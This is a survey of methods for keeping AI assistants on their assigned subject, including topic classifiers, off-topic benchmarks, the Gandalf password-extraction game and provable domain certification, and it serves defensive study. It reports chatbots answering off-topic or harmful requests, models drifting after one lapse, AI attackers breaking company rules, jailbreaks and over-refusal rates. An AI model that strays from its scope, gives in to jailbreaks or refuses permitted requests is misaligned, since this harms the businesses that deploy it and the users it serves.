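Many agents also write shell commands, which can delete files or open network connections. NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* describes a tool that builds grammars for commands in Bash, a common shell language, from their help pages. A grammar for the search command "grep", for example, lists its options and the type of value each one takes.

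In NVIDIA's test of 13 small models on 299 tasks, the new method raised the average success rate from 62.5% to 75.2%. The weakest model improved the most, from 16.7% to 59.2%. Across all the models, the method fixed 676 failures but caused 181 new ones. It did not help on tasks with loops and chains of commands, where the average success rate was 69.4% before and 69.0% after.

These results measure whether the models completed their tasks, not whether the commands were safe. NVIDIA states that the grammars don't prove a command is safe, and a valid command can still delete the wrong folder. The grammar for "curl", which transfers data over a network, may allow hundreds of options. A developer could add policy rules, such as permitting only encrypted web addresses, requiring a time limit or banning destructive options.

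Enforcing those rules would require a change to NVIDIA's procedure. After the model writes a command under the grammar, a separate program checks the syntax. If it finds an error, the model tries again without the grammar. This is sensible when the aim is to complete more tasks, but a policy written into the grammar wouldn't apply to the second attempt.

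## NVIDIA's topic control and assistants held to one subject

A subject such as banking has no exact boundary, unlike a list of permitted commands, so a system that keeps an assistant on one subject has to judge whether each message is on topic.

Company chatbots often fail to stay on their assigned subject. According to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, the startup Sierra apologised to the clothing company Gap after someone got Gap's shopping chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. A reporter also found that the chatbot of AutoRabit, which makes tools for software developers, gave dosing advice on magic mushrooms.

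An assistant's topic scope is the set of requests its developer wants it to answer. For a bank's assistant, these cases are hard:

- **A borderline question.** A customer asks how much tax is due on savings interest.
- **A gradual drift.** A customer asks about savings rates, then about inflation, then about which party would bring inflation down.
- **A mixed message.** A customer asks for the fee on a foreign transfer and also which foreign shares to buy.

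### NeMo Guardrails and written paths

In NeMo Guardrails, the 2023 toolkit from NVIDIA, the developer gives each kind of request a short label, such as "ask about politics", with a few example messages, and then writes a path, called a dialogue flow, that sets out what the assistant does next. As Rebedea and colleagues describe it, the toolkit handles each message in three steps:

1. It finds the most similar example messages and shows them to a language model, which writes a label for the new message.
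2. If the label matches a flow, the toolkit takes the next step from that flow. For a political question, this might be to tell the user that the assistant cannot answer. If no flow matches, the language model chooses the next step.
3. The language model writes a reply based on that step.

The toolkit follows a matching flow exactly, but the match depends on how the model labels the question. If the model labels the question about parties as one about inflation, the flow for politics does not start.

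Rebedea and colleagues tested this on 231 banking messages covering 77 kinds of request. The toolkit needed at least three example messages per label to work well. GPT-3.5 Turbo varied the wording of its labels so much that the team suggests accepting close matches as well as exact ones. These results are now dated, and the test of distinguishing between banking requests did not measure how well the toolkit kept other subjects out.

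### CantTalkAboutThis and planted distractions

Writing a flow for every kind of request takes a lot of work. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, instead trained models to follow a scope described in ordinary sentences. GPT-4 Turbo wrote instructions for 540 assistants in nine fields, including health, tax and travel. An AI model then wrote two on-topic conversations for each assistant, 1,080 in all.

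Next, the model wrote five distractors for each conversation. These are off-topic user messages, such as asking how to get a pilot's licence just after booking a flight. In the training data, the assistant responds to every distractor with the same message, apologizing that it can only answer questions related to the scenario.

The team excluded banking conversations from the training data and used them for testing. Two experts also wrote 100 distractors by hand for 20 of those conversations.

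| Model | AI-written distractors caught | Human-written distractors caught | Permitted messages refused, human-written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.6% | 38.3% | 0.5% |
| Mixtral | 47.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before this training | 22.9% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's data | 99.2% | 74.7% | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's data | 99.8% | 94.9% | 3.3% |

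These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between the first two columns still matters. The human-written distractors were closer to the subject. If an assistant has just confirmed a flight to Miami, a question about the best beaches near Miami is harder to recognise as off topic than a request for a good book. The question about tax on interest is hard to recognise for the same reason.

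The scores may exaggerate the benefit of training, because the team detected refusals by looking for phrases from the standard apology, which the trained models had practised. Every model had instructions to use that apology, but an untrained model that steered the customer back to banking in its own words could have counted as a failure.

### TopicControl as a separate judge

NVIDIA used the Mixtral version of this data to train TopicControl, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B. It reads the developer's rules and the conversation up to the user's latest message, then outputs either "on-topic" or "off-topic". In NVIDIA's example, the rules prohibit talk of travel and the user asks for the most popular beach in Barcelona, so the output is "off-topic". The main model answers only messages classified as "on-topic". Classifiers for dangerous subjects also screen messages for a separate main model,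 but with TopicControl the developer chooses the subjects.

The best evidence of TopicControl's accuracy comes from a very similar model that Sreedhar and colleagues built on Llama 3 8B. It caught 81% of the human-written distractors, compared with 16% for Llama 3 8B before training, and refused 0.5% of permitted messages. These rates are measured, whereas a method called domain certification offers a provable limit on off-topic output.

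TopicControl checks only the user's message, so it can't stop the main model from going off topic in its answer. One sample rule in NVIDIA's *Topic Control* requires professional and accurate responses, which a check on incoming messages can't enforce.

Judging messages against a long list of rules is difficult even for much larger models. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well 15 systems could identify which rules in a written policy a conversation had broken. The best, GPT-5.5, identified the exact set in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level and 12.9% at the hardest. TopicControl's task is easier because it only has to detect whether a message breaks at least one rule.

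### Allowed topics and denied topics

A developer can define the scope by listing the topics to answer or the topics to refuse. Suppose the bank's allowed list is accounts, cards and payments, and its denied list is politics, medicine and investment advice. A judge that applied each list literally would give these results:

| Message | Allowed list only | Denied list only |
|---|---|---|
| How do I replace a lost card? | Answer | Answer |
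| Thanks, have a good evening | Refuse | Answer |
| How much tax will I pay on my interest? | Refuse | Answer |
| Write me a computer program | Refuse | Answer |
| Which party should I vote for? | Refuse | Refuse |

A list of allowed topics produces false positives, because the developer forgets harmless things that customers say. Listing denied topics instead produces false negatives, because nobody can list every subject unrelated to the business; few clothing shops, for example, would think to prohibit questions about Nazi Germany.

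NVIDIA's sample rules are mostly prohibitions, such as not discussing other companies' products. But one rule bars anything unrelated to the company's policies, which in effect turns the whole list into a list of allowed topics. In CantTalkAboutThis, by contrast, about 24% of the instructions named permitted subjects and only 2% named prohibited ones, so TopicControl was probably trained less on prohibitions.

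Some developers use both lists. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. Its filter permits greetings and questions about submissions, data formats and methods in structural biology. It declines sales pitches, job applications and spam. Using both lists settles the common cases, but the developer still needs a rule for messages that match neither list or both. If the bank denies "tax advice" and allows "accounts", the question about interest matches both.

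For a bank, a list of allowed subjects with a few denied exceptions is probably better, since no one could list every subject outside banking. The assistant could then tell the customer how much interest the account earned and suggest a tax adviser for the rest. A filter that only accepts or rejects messages can't produce that answer, so the main model needs to be given the rule too.

### Singapore's detector and the test of real messages

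Before launch, a developer has no real user messages to train or test a filter on. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency built a filter without them. The agency defined a message as off topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It then used GPT-4o to generate over two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, split evenly between on topic and off topic. The pairs included very short messages and messages in several languages.

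The team trained small classifiers on part of this data. Each classifier reads both the system prompt and the message, so it can work for a new assistant without retraining. On 17,201 AI-written pairs, the better one caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off topic. Instructing GPT-4o to refuse off-topic requests did nearly as well, at 97% and 94%. Measuring the message's similarity to the system prompt caught only 42%.

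The classifier takes about 0.03 seconds per message and outputs the probability that the message is off-topic. Each developer chooses a cut-off, usually between 0.4 and 0.6. A lower cut-off catches more off-topic messages but also blocks more legitimate ones. The agency has used the detector internally since September 2024.

Chua and colleagues also found that their classifiers flagged between 74% and 99% of the requests in three collections of harmful prompts. This result is less impressive because they paired each prompt with a randomly chosen narrow assistant, for which almost any harmful request would be off topic. A question about hiding income from the tax office could still seem on topic for a tax assistant.

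Real messages are much harder to classify. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built a similar filter at JPMorgan, using real on-topic messages and AI-written off-topic ones. They tested it on 200 real messages to a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. People had labelled 46 of these off topic. Fence classified 76% correctly and GPT-5.2 72%, but a filter that let everything through would have scored 77%.

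The published F1 scores, which balance missed messages against false alarms, and the accuracy figures together imply that Fence caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic messages and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 others. GPT-5.2 caught about two and wrongly flagged about 12. Another AI model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt, and GPT-5.2 might have done better with a carefully written one. The test is also small, and the product is narrow enough that many ordinary banking questions may have counted as off topic. Even so, a developer should confirm a 99% score on AI-written messages with real ones before trusting it.

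### OffTopicEval

Many developers use no separate filter and rely on the main model to follow its instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, each with permitted and forbidden behaviour, examples and a standard refusal. Each assistant received:

- 50 questions within its scope, which three people had checked
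- 3,351 factual exam questions outside its scope
- the same exam questions after an AI model had reworded them to look on topic

The team also translated the questions into Chinese and Hindi. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of permitted questions accepted and the average share of off-topic questions refused, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The English results include:

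| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
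| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

Qwen3 235B and GPT-4o mini have about the same overall score, but Qwen3 answered most of the disguised questions, while GPT-4o mini refused a third of the permitted ones. A shop would probably prefer Qwen3's fault, while a hospital would probably prefer GPT-4o mini's.

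Newer models have since replaced all of these. The plain questions were also easy to recognise as off-topic, because exam questions have little to do with banking. OffTopicEval therefore provides little evidence about borderline cases, such as questions about tax on interest.

Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after the user's message that told the model to disregard that message, focus on the system prompt and then respond appropriately. With Llama 3.3, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, while acceptance of permitted questions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions rose from 63.4% to 73.4%. But acceptance of permitted questions fell from 73.7% to 37.1% with Gemma 3 27B, and from 96.7% to 56.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Having the model briefly restate the question before answering usually did less harm to acceptance of permitted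 questions, but it improved Llama's refusals much less. A developer needs to test either fix on permitted questions as well as forbidden ones.

### Conversations that drift

A model that has answered one off-topic question is more likely to answer the next. Lei and colleagues measured this with a human-resources assistant. After Llama 3.3 answered one disguised question, its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of the plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%.

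*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3, on companies' own rules. The models broke the rules in 0.2% to 3.9% of tests with a single message, and in 0.1% to 7.9% with simple conversations of several messages. When an AI attacker planned the conversation, the range was 25.1% to 84.4%. In that last test, a rule counted as broken if any of five strategies worked, so the range overstates the risk from one conversation. Still, the results suggest that a longer conversation is not very dangerous unless someone is steering it.

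A filter needs earlier messages to detect drift. If the bank's customer ends with "And who would do that best?", that message doesn't mention politics. TopicControl processes the whole conversation, so it could identify what the question refers to. Singapore's classifier processes only the system prompt and one message, and Chua and colleagues list longer conversations as future work.

### Messages that mix permitted and forbidden requests

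Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Single-Policy* that 47.6% of 1,000 labelled cases from chatbots in use involved more than one of the company's rules. Chatbots made mistakes on these cases about three times as often as on the others. In one example, a customer's question involves both a product and diabetes. The chatbot may describe the product but not give personal medical advice, so it should answer only part of the question.

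The team's benchmark, COPAL, has 900 such messages for 30 invented companies. Each message comes with a list of what the answer must include and what it must avoid, and an AI judge checks both. Across nine models, 33.1% of answers were wrong. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate at 15.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3%, and the worst model reached 49.3%. GPT-5.5 also wrote the test messages, which may have helped it.

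The team then split the messages into questions that each involved one rule. The five models in this comparison got only 2.4% to 4.2% of these wrong. If mistakes on separate rules were independent, an error rate of 4.2% would rise to about 12% for a message with three rules. The actual rates were 15.9% to 49.3%, so combining rules is difficult in itself. Most failures were one-sided. For example, a bank's assistant asked for a transfer fee and share recommendations might give both or refuse both. TopicControl would have to make one of these mistakes, because it accepts or rejects the whole message.

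Liu and colleagues also tested three city governments' public chatbots with 30 messages each, and 44 of the 90 answers were wrong. The team wrote these messages to be difficult, so residents probably see fewer errors.

Newer models still break companies' rules quite often. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found violations in 22% to 24% of runs with the four best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark covers the conduct of company agents, not topic scope in particular.

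### What restrictions cost legitimate users

A restriction can make answers worse without blocking any, so a developer who counts only refusals would miss the problem. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Gandalf the Red*, using a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. They sent legitimate requests to a chatbot with no defence and to versions with defensive instructions. Strong instructions made the answers considerably shorter and changed their content, while weaker instructions had a smaller effect.

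These instructions protected a password, not a subject, and shorter answers aren't always worse. But a long list of topic rules in the main model's instructions could plausibly shorten its answers too. A separate judge avoids this because the main model never receives the rules and answers permitted messages as usual. Developers face a trade-off, though, because the main model needs the rules to answer only the permitted part of a mixed message.

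The number of legitimate requests a defence blocked also depended heavily on the users. Pfister and colleagues compared 1,000 general requests with 60 legitimate ones they wrote to look suspicious, and most defences gave very different results on the two sets. A bank should therefore measure false positives on its own customers' messages.

Narrowing the scope made the chatbot easier to defend. Against GPT-4, players beat an average of 1.73 levels when it was a general assistant and 1.37 when its instructions limited it to particular topics. For GPT-4o mini the figures were 1.50 and 1.12, and for GPT-3.5 they were 1.95 and 1.81. The team measured the effect on legitimate users only for the general assistant, so the study doesn't show whether the narrower scope made the chatbot less useful.

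Pfister and colleagues also tried ending a session after a set number of blocked messages. With a limit of three, the combined defences stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every individual check. Such a limit could help against users who repeatedly try to move the assistant off its subject, but it could also end the session of a customer who asked three borderline questions about tax.

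## Domain certification and a provable limit on off-topic answers

A test score such as TopicControl's 81% applies only to messages like those in the test, and users can always write different ones. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, looked for a limit that holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented. Their example is a health service's chatbot that should never explain how to commit tax fraud.

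Domain certification uses two kinds of certificate. An atomic certificate is an upper limit on the probability that the system gives one exact answer, whatever the user types. A domain certificate is the highest of these limits across a set of forbidden answers. Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so in practice the researchers use a sample of off-topic texts.

The developer decides which outputs count as forbidden. Gibberish is off topic for a health chatbot, but it harms nobody, so the developer can leave it out of the forbidden set. A love poem is harmless too, but a developer might still forbid poems because writing them for free uses computing power.

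### How VALID works

The team's algorithm, VALID, uses an ordinary language model as the main model and a much smaller one as the guide. The developer trains the guide from scratch, using only text from the permitted domain. The guide receives the finished answer but not the user's prompt.

1. The main model writes a complete answer, y, to the prompt, x.
2. VALID computes the main model's probability for that answer, L(y|x), and the guide's, G(y).
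3. If L(y|x) is at most c times G(y), VALID releases the answer.
4. If not, VALID discards it and the main model tries again, up to T times. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

GUARD also discards drafts, but it checks them against a rule, while VALID compares two probabilities.

Suppose a bank sets c to 1,000 and allows one draw. The guide has read only banking text, so it gives a particular answer recommending a political party a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. The chance that a customer receives this answer depends on the prompt as follows:

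| Prompt | Main model's probability for the answer | Ratio to the guide's | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary banking question | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Question that edges towards politics | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | 10⁻¹² |
| Successful jailbreak | 50% | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0 |

The jailbreak fails because it makes the answer too likely under the main model compared with the guide. An attacker who wants this exact answer has to find a prompt that makes it likely, but no more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the guide. The attacker can therefore raise the probability of getting the answer to at most 10⁻¹².

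### Deriving the bound

On each draw, the main model produces y with probability L(y|x). Over T draws, the chance that it produces y at least once is therefore at most T × L(y|x). There are then two cases. If L(y|x) is more than c × G(y), VALID always discards y, and the chance of release is zero. If L(y|x) is at most c × G(y), we can substitute this into the first limit:

probability of releasing y ≤ T × L(y|x) ≤ T × c × G(y)

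The guide doesn't take the prompt x as input, so x doesn't appear on the right-hand side and the limit is the same for every prompt. The proof requires no assumptions about how attacks work or how well the main model resists them.

The published version replaces c with 2^(kN), where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a setting. This gives a limit of 2^(kN) × T × G(y). The derivation is the same, because N depends only on the answer.

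The adjustment is necessary because the ratio between the two models' probabilities grows with the length of the answer. In an example from the paper, the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic answer and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio for an on-topic answer doubles with every token. With c fixed at 1,000, VALID would release a nine-token on-topic answer (ratio 512) but reject a ten-token one (ratio 1,024).

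With k = 2, the permitted ratio is multiplied by four for each token, so for a ten-token answer it is about a million. The on-topic answer passes easily, but the off-topic answer fails because its ratio is ten billion. The probability of returning the off-topic answer in one draw is at most (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

### The original experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For Shakespeare, the off-topic texts included film reviews and an old Bible. For computer science they included news on other subjects, and for medicine they included general-knowledge answers. The main models were Gemma 2 2B and, for medicine, Llama 3 8B. The guides had 34 million to 184 million parameters.

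When the team set k so that VALID rejected 10% of good answers, 95% of the off-topic texts in every domain had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. Limits this small are not very impressive, because any particular long text is improbable. In the example above, the main model assigns its own ten-token answer a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰.

A fairer measure compares the limit with the main model's own probability of giving the same answer to an ordinary question. For the medical system, the limit was lower by a median factor of about 10²⁴, and by a factor of at least two million for 99% of the off-topic texts. The gap would be larger if the main model were under attack.

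The results were more uneven when Llama wrote the off-topic answers itself. The median factor rose to 10³³, but for at least a tenth of the answers, the limit was around 100 million times higher than the probability Llama gave them without an attack.

The domain certificate depends on the worst text in the sample. To bring every limit down to 10⁻⁵, the medical system had to reject 15% of good answers. Allowing five draws roughly halved the rejections over much of the range of settings and only multiplied the limit by five. If each draw had failed independently, five draws would have reduced a 15% rejection rate to less than 0.01%, so VALID must be repeatedly rejecting answers to the same questions.

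A developer could use the guide alone to answer questions, since it is trained only on the domain, but it may be less accurate. On a toy task of rearranging characters, a small model trained this way produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

### A second team's results

*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested VALID on a wider range of off-topic text, including real conversations with chatbots. On one collection of these conversations, VALID could only get a domain certificate below 1, and so set any limit at all, by rejecting more than half of good medical answers.

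They also proposed replacing the guide with PRISM, which starts from Llama 3.2 1B, a model that already has general knowledge. They trained it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 others. One version, PRISM-GA, learns to give medical answers high probabilities and other answers low ones. Another, PRISM-BC, is a classifier that scores the whole answer.

Both teams measured how much certification reduces performance on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering benchmark. A question counts as correct only if the main model picks the right option and the system would also release the benchmark's written answer.

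| System | No certificate | Limit of 10⁻⁵ | Limit of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two VALID rows use the same guide, so the difference most likely comes from the list of off-topic texts. A more varied list is more likely to contain an answer to which the guide assigns a high probability, and one such answer forces a stricter setting for all answers. A certificate of 10⁻⁵ therefore means little unless readers know which texts were on the list.

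The guide's training data matters just as much. Emde and colleagues trained their guide on PubMedQA. On medical questions from MMLU, which are written in a different style, the system scored only 37.1% at a limit of 1 and 14.1% at a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. The questions were in the right domain, but their answers differed too much from the guide's training text.

### One answer and all answers

The certificate's most serious weakness is that it limits the probability of each off-topic answer separately, while billions of different wordings might give a user the same help with tax fraud.

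Emde and colleagues give the example of a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from a forbidden list per year. They suggest limiting the probability of each forbidden answer to about 10⁻⁹ per request. The system handles about 315 million requests a year, so this limit is low enough if the list has only one answer. But if the list has 10,000 answers, the certificate allows about 3,000 forbidden answers a year.

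For a finite list of answers, a developer could easily get a better certificate with a filter that blocks every answer on the list. Each listed answer then has a limit of exactly zero, whatever the prompt, and the filter rejects no other answers. But rewording gets around it, as it does with banned words. VALID improves on such a filter by giving a limit for any answer, listed or not, though the developer still has to estimate from samples how low the limits are for unlisted answers, as with an ordinary classifier.

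The total probability of off-topic answers can be limited in principle. VALID takes its acceptance rule from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), where it was meant to stop models from reproducing copyrighted work. If every answer is at most c times as likely as it is under a safe model, then adding up the probabilities shows that the same limit holds for any set of answers. For example, if the safe model writes off-topic text once in a million answers and c is 1,000, the system writes it at most once in a thousand answers when it draws only once.

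VALID's adjustment for length makes such a total almost useless. On medical questions, k = 5.35 best separated good answers from off-topic ones. This setting allows the ratio to grow about 41-fold with each token, so c is about 10¹⁶ for ten-token answers. The total is then limited only if the guide's chance of writing *any* off-topic answer of that length is below one in 10¹⁶, which is very unlikely for a small model that samples from its full vocabulary. Without the adjustment, however, VALID would reject most long answers.

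PRISM-BC is even further from limiting the total probability of off-topic answers. The proof for single answers requires only that G(y) not depend on the prompt, so G(y) can be a classifier's score instead of a probability. But unlike probabilities, a classifier's scores don't have to add up to one over all possible answers, which also makes very small limits easy to produce. PRISM-GA's median improvement over the main model was a number with thousands of digits, which reflects the guide's scoring more than the risk to a bank.

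### Limits on the total

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do prove a limit on the total, using several full models instead of a guide. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it and computes every model's probability for that answer. With three models, of which two are assumed safe, the chance of releasing the answer is the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If two models give an answer a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the third gives it 50%, the chance of releasing it once drawn is about six in a billion.

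The algorithm tries up to R times before it declines. For any set of unwanted answers, the chance of releasing one is at most R times the average chance under the two safest models. This bound holds even if nobody has defined the set or knows which models are safe. Suppose two of three banking assistants would each answer a particular prompt off topic once in 10,000 times. With R = 5, the chance that the combined system would do so is at most five in 10,000.

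But these models take the prompt as input, so the limit is only as good as their behaviour on that prompt. If a jailbreak works on all three, the limit may be worthless, and Kalai and colleagues note that many jailbreaks work across models. The algorithm also declines to answer when the models rarely produce the same text, which is common with long answers, so it is better suited to short ones such as yes or no. VALID avoids both problems because its guide does not take the prompt as input and its test allows for length, but those choices leave it without a useful total.

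*Anchored Decoding* (2026) instead works token by token. It keeps each next-token distribution within a small KL divergence of a safe model's, and proves that these allowances add up to a limit for the whole text. Unlike with VALID, the user can see text before the answer is complete. But KL divergence is an average, so limiting it restricts rare events much less than a limit on every answer does. If a safe model goes off topic once in a million times, a KL limit of 9 bits would still let the system do so half the time. Under Vyas and colleagues' rule, which applies to every answer, 9 bits would allow about one time in 2,000.

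### Why it suits narrow assistants

The guide's probability for an answer doesn't depend on the question, so it can't be used to check whether the two fit. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is a good reply to a question about tax returns and bad advice on how often to shower, but the guide gives it the same probability both times. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the word "shower" would be in the text the guide scores.

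VALID can also release answers that are partly off topic, because the length adjustment in effect averages over the whole text. With the probabilities from the ten-token example and k = 2, it would release an answer with up to 43% of its tokens off topic. An answer from a bank's assistant that correctly gave a transfer fee and then recommended some shares could easily pass.

The certificate also doesn't cover harm within the domain. Zhang and colleagues had a model write convincing explanations for wrong answers to medical questions. When they compared a randomly chosen correct answer with a false one, VALID's score favoured the correct one about 80% of the time. The figure was 84% for Llama 3.2 1B with no extra training and 92% for PRISM-BC. Patients would need a much more reliable score than any of these. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID can probably keep a model from discussing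 other subjects but can't align it.

Off-topic text that uses the domain's vocabulary is also difficult to detect. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 maths problems in the form of medical stories. VALID rejected 86% of them, but at that setting it also rejected 17% of real medical answers. PRISM-BC made no mistakes on this test.

This approach best suits assistants with a small, distinctive subject and plenty of sample answers, such as one that explains a bank's card fees. A general assistant has to discuss tax, medicine, politics and poetry, so its guide would need training on all of them and would give few answers a low probability. The assistant's most dangerous answers would also often be on permitted subjects. A chemistry guide good enough to accept a lesson on oxidisers would probably also give a fairly high probability to instructions for an explosive.

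## Cohere's Safety Modes and settings chosen by the developer

One model often has to serve products with opposite needs. A hospital's assistant has to discuss stab wounds, overdoses and sexual health in detail, while a children's tutor should avoid most of that. A single policy would be too strict for the hospital or too loose for the tutor, and training a separate model for each customer is expensive. The same model can serve both if the developer sets a mode for each product in advance. The developer already knows who the product is for, so the system doesn't have to work out each user's age or, as TopicControl does, the subject of each message.

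Cohere, a company that sells language models mainly to businesses, launched a feature of this kind in August 2024 with *Introducing Safety Modes*.

### The settings and what they permit

The developer chooses a mode through a parameter called safety_mode. According to Cohere's *Chat* documentation, the parameter selects a safety instruction, which Cohere's system inserts into the prompt. The mode is therefore a written instruction like any other. Cohere's *Safety Modes* gives the wording for two models, Command R7B and Command A:

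| Subject | Strict | Contextual (the default) |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, hate, misinformation, sex | Reject any amount | Give information and creative writing, but nothing that could lead to harm |
| Profanity | Avoid | No rule |
| Illegal or regulated activities | Give no instructions | Nothing that could lead to harm |
| Child sexual abuse material | Reject | Reject |

Oracle, which offers Cohere's models on its cloud service, says in *Add Safety Modes to Cohere Models in OCI Generative AI* that contextual mode allows profanity.

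Cohere gives the example of a request to explain "in gory detail" how people died of the plague. The model describes the disease in contextual mode but declines in strict mode because the details may cause distress. The refusal follows the strict-mode instruction, though a history teacher would consider it a false positive.

Cohere's older models have a third setting, "OFF", which omits the safety instruction. The company dropped this option starting with Command R7B, released in late 2024. Built-in protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, apply in every setting.

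The developer can't switch these protections off, but they don't always work. *Command A* (Team Cohere, 2025) reports a test of the model without any safety instruction, using prompts meant to draw out harmful content. On child sexual exploitation, 87.5% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 98.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.7% for GPT-4o.

The feature's coverage has two gaps. Cohere warns that the modes are not optimised for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is on. Also, when the developer supplies tools or documents, the mode is always contextual, even if the developer selected another. A children's tutor that looks things up in a textbook could therefore run in contextual mode although its developer had chosen strict. The developer would have to write the stricter rules into their own system message. In an example prompt from Cohere, that message takes priority over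 both the default instructions and the user's.

### How well models obey the modes

Team Cohere wrote two sets of test requests for each mode, one that the model should always answer and one that it should always refuse. The published accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two sets. In contextual mode, Command A wrongly refused 8.3% of the permitted requests and answered 91.7%. Its accuracy was 75.4%, so it refused 2 × 75.4 − 91.7 = 59.1% of the forbidden requests. The table gives the results of the same calculation for four other models. Models from other companies received Cohere's instructions as a system message or as the first message.

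| Model | Contextual: permitted answered | Contextual: forbidden refused | Strict: permitted answered | Strict: forbidden refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 92% | 59% | 90% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 77% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 25% | 96% | 40% |
| Command R7B | 86% | 36% | 93% | 32% |

Most of the models followed strict mode better than contextual mode, probably because strict mode mainly requires a model to recognise a subject, while contextual mode requires it to judge whether an answer on that subject could do harm. Command R7B is the exception, and its low refusal rates suggest that a small model may hardly respond to the setting.

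Claude 3.5 Sonnet did at least as well as Command A in strict mode, although Anthropic had no obvious reason to train it on Cohere's wording. A model that follows instructions well may therefore not need special training to obey a broad mode. The comparison is a little unfair to Command A, because Cohere built the permitted requests from the mistakes of one of its earlier models. All five models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date.

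### A crime novelist's request

Suppose a crime novelist uses a writing assistant built on Command A and asks for a scene in which a detective finds a man stabbed to death in his kitchen.

If the developer chose strict mode, the prompt already contains a rule against any violence when the novelist's message arrives. The model should decline, and perhaps offer a scene that begins after the police have removed the body. If this request is typical of the test set, the model has about a 15% chance of writing the violent scene anyway.

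In contextual mode, the model should write the scene, including the blood. If the novelist then asks for a real poison that a pathologist would miss, and the dose the murderer should use, the model should write the poisoning but leave out the working details. This is a much harder judgement than the one in strict mode. Of the requests of this kind that it should have refused, Command A refused only 59%.

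Neither mode suits a publisher that accepts stabbings but not dismemberment. For that, the developer has to describe the line in words.

### Policies written in plain language

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow such descriptions, which they call safety configs. One config, for a games studio, would allow the novelist's kitchen scene because it permits fights, blood and dead bodies, but it forbids severed limbs.

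The training method, CoSAlign, teaches the model that the right answer to a request depends on the policy:

1. The team sorted the risks in about 40,000 prompts into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violation.
2. They paired each prompt with four policies that permit different categories, so that the same request is acceptable under some policies and not under others.
3. GPT-4o, and a version of it without safety training, wrote several answers to each pair.
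4. An AI judge gave each answer penalty points: a few for each permitted risk it contained, more for failing to address the request, and most for each forbidden risk.
5. The team trained the model to prefer answers with fewer points, using 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

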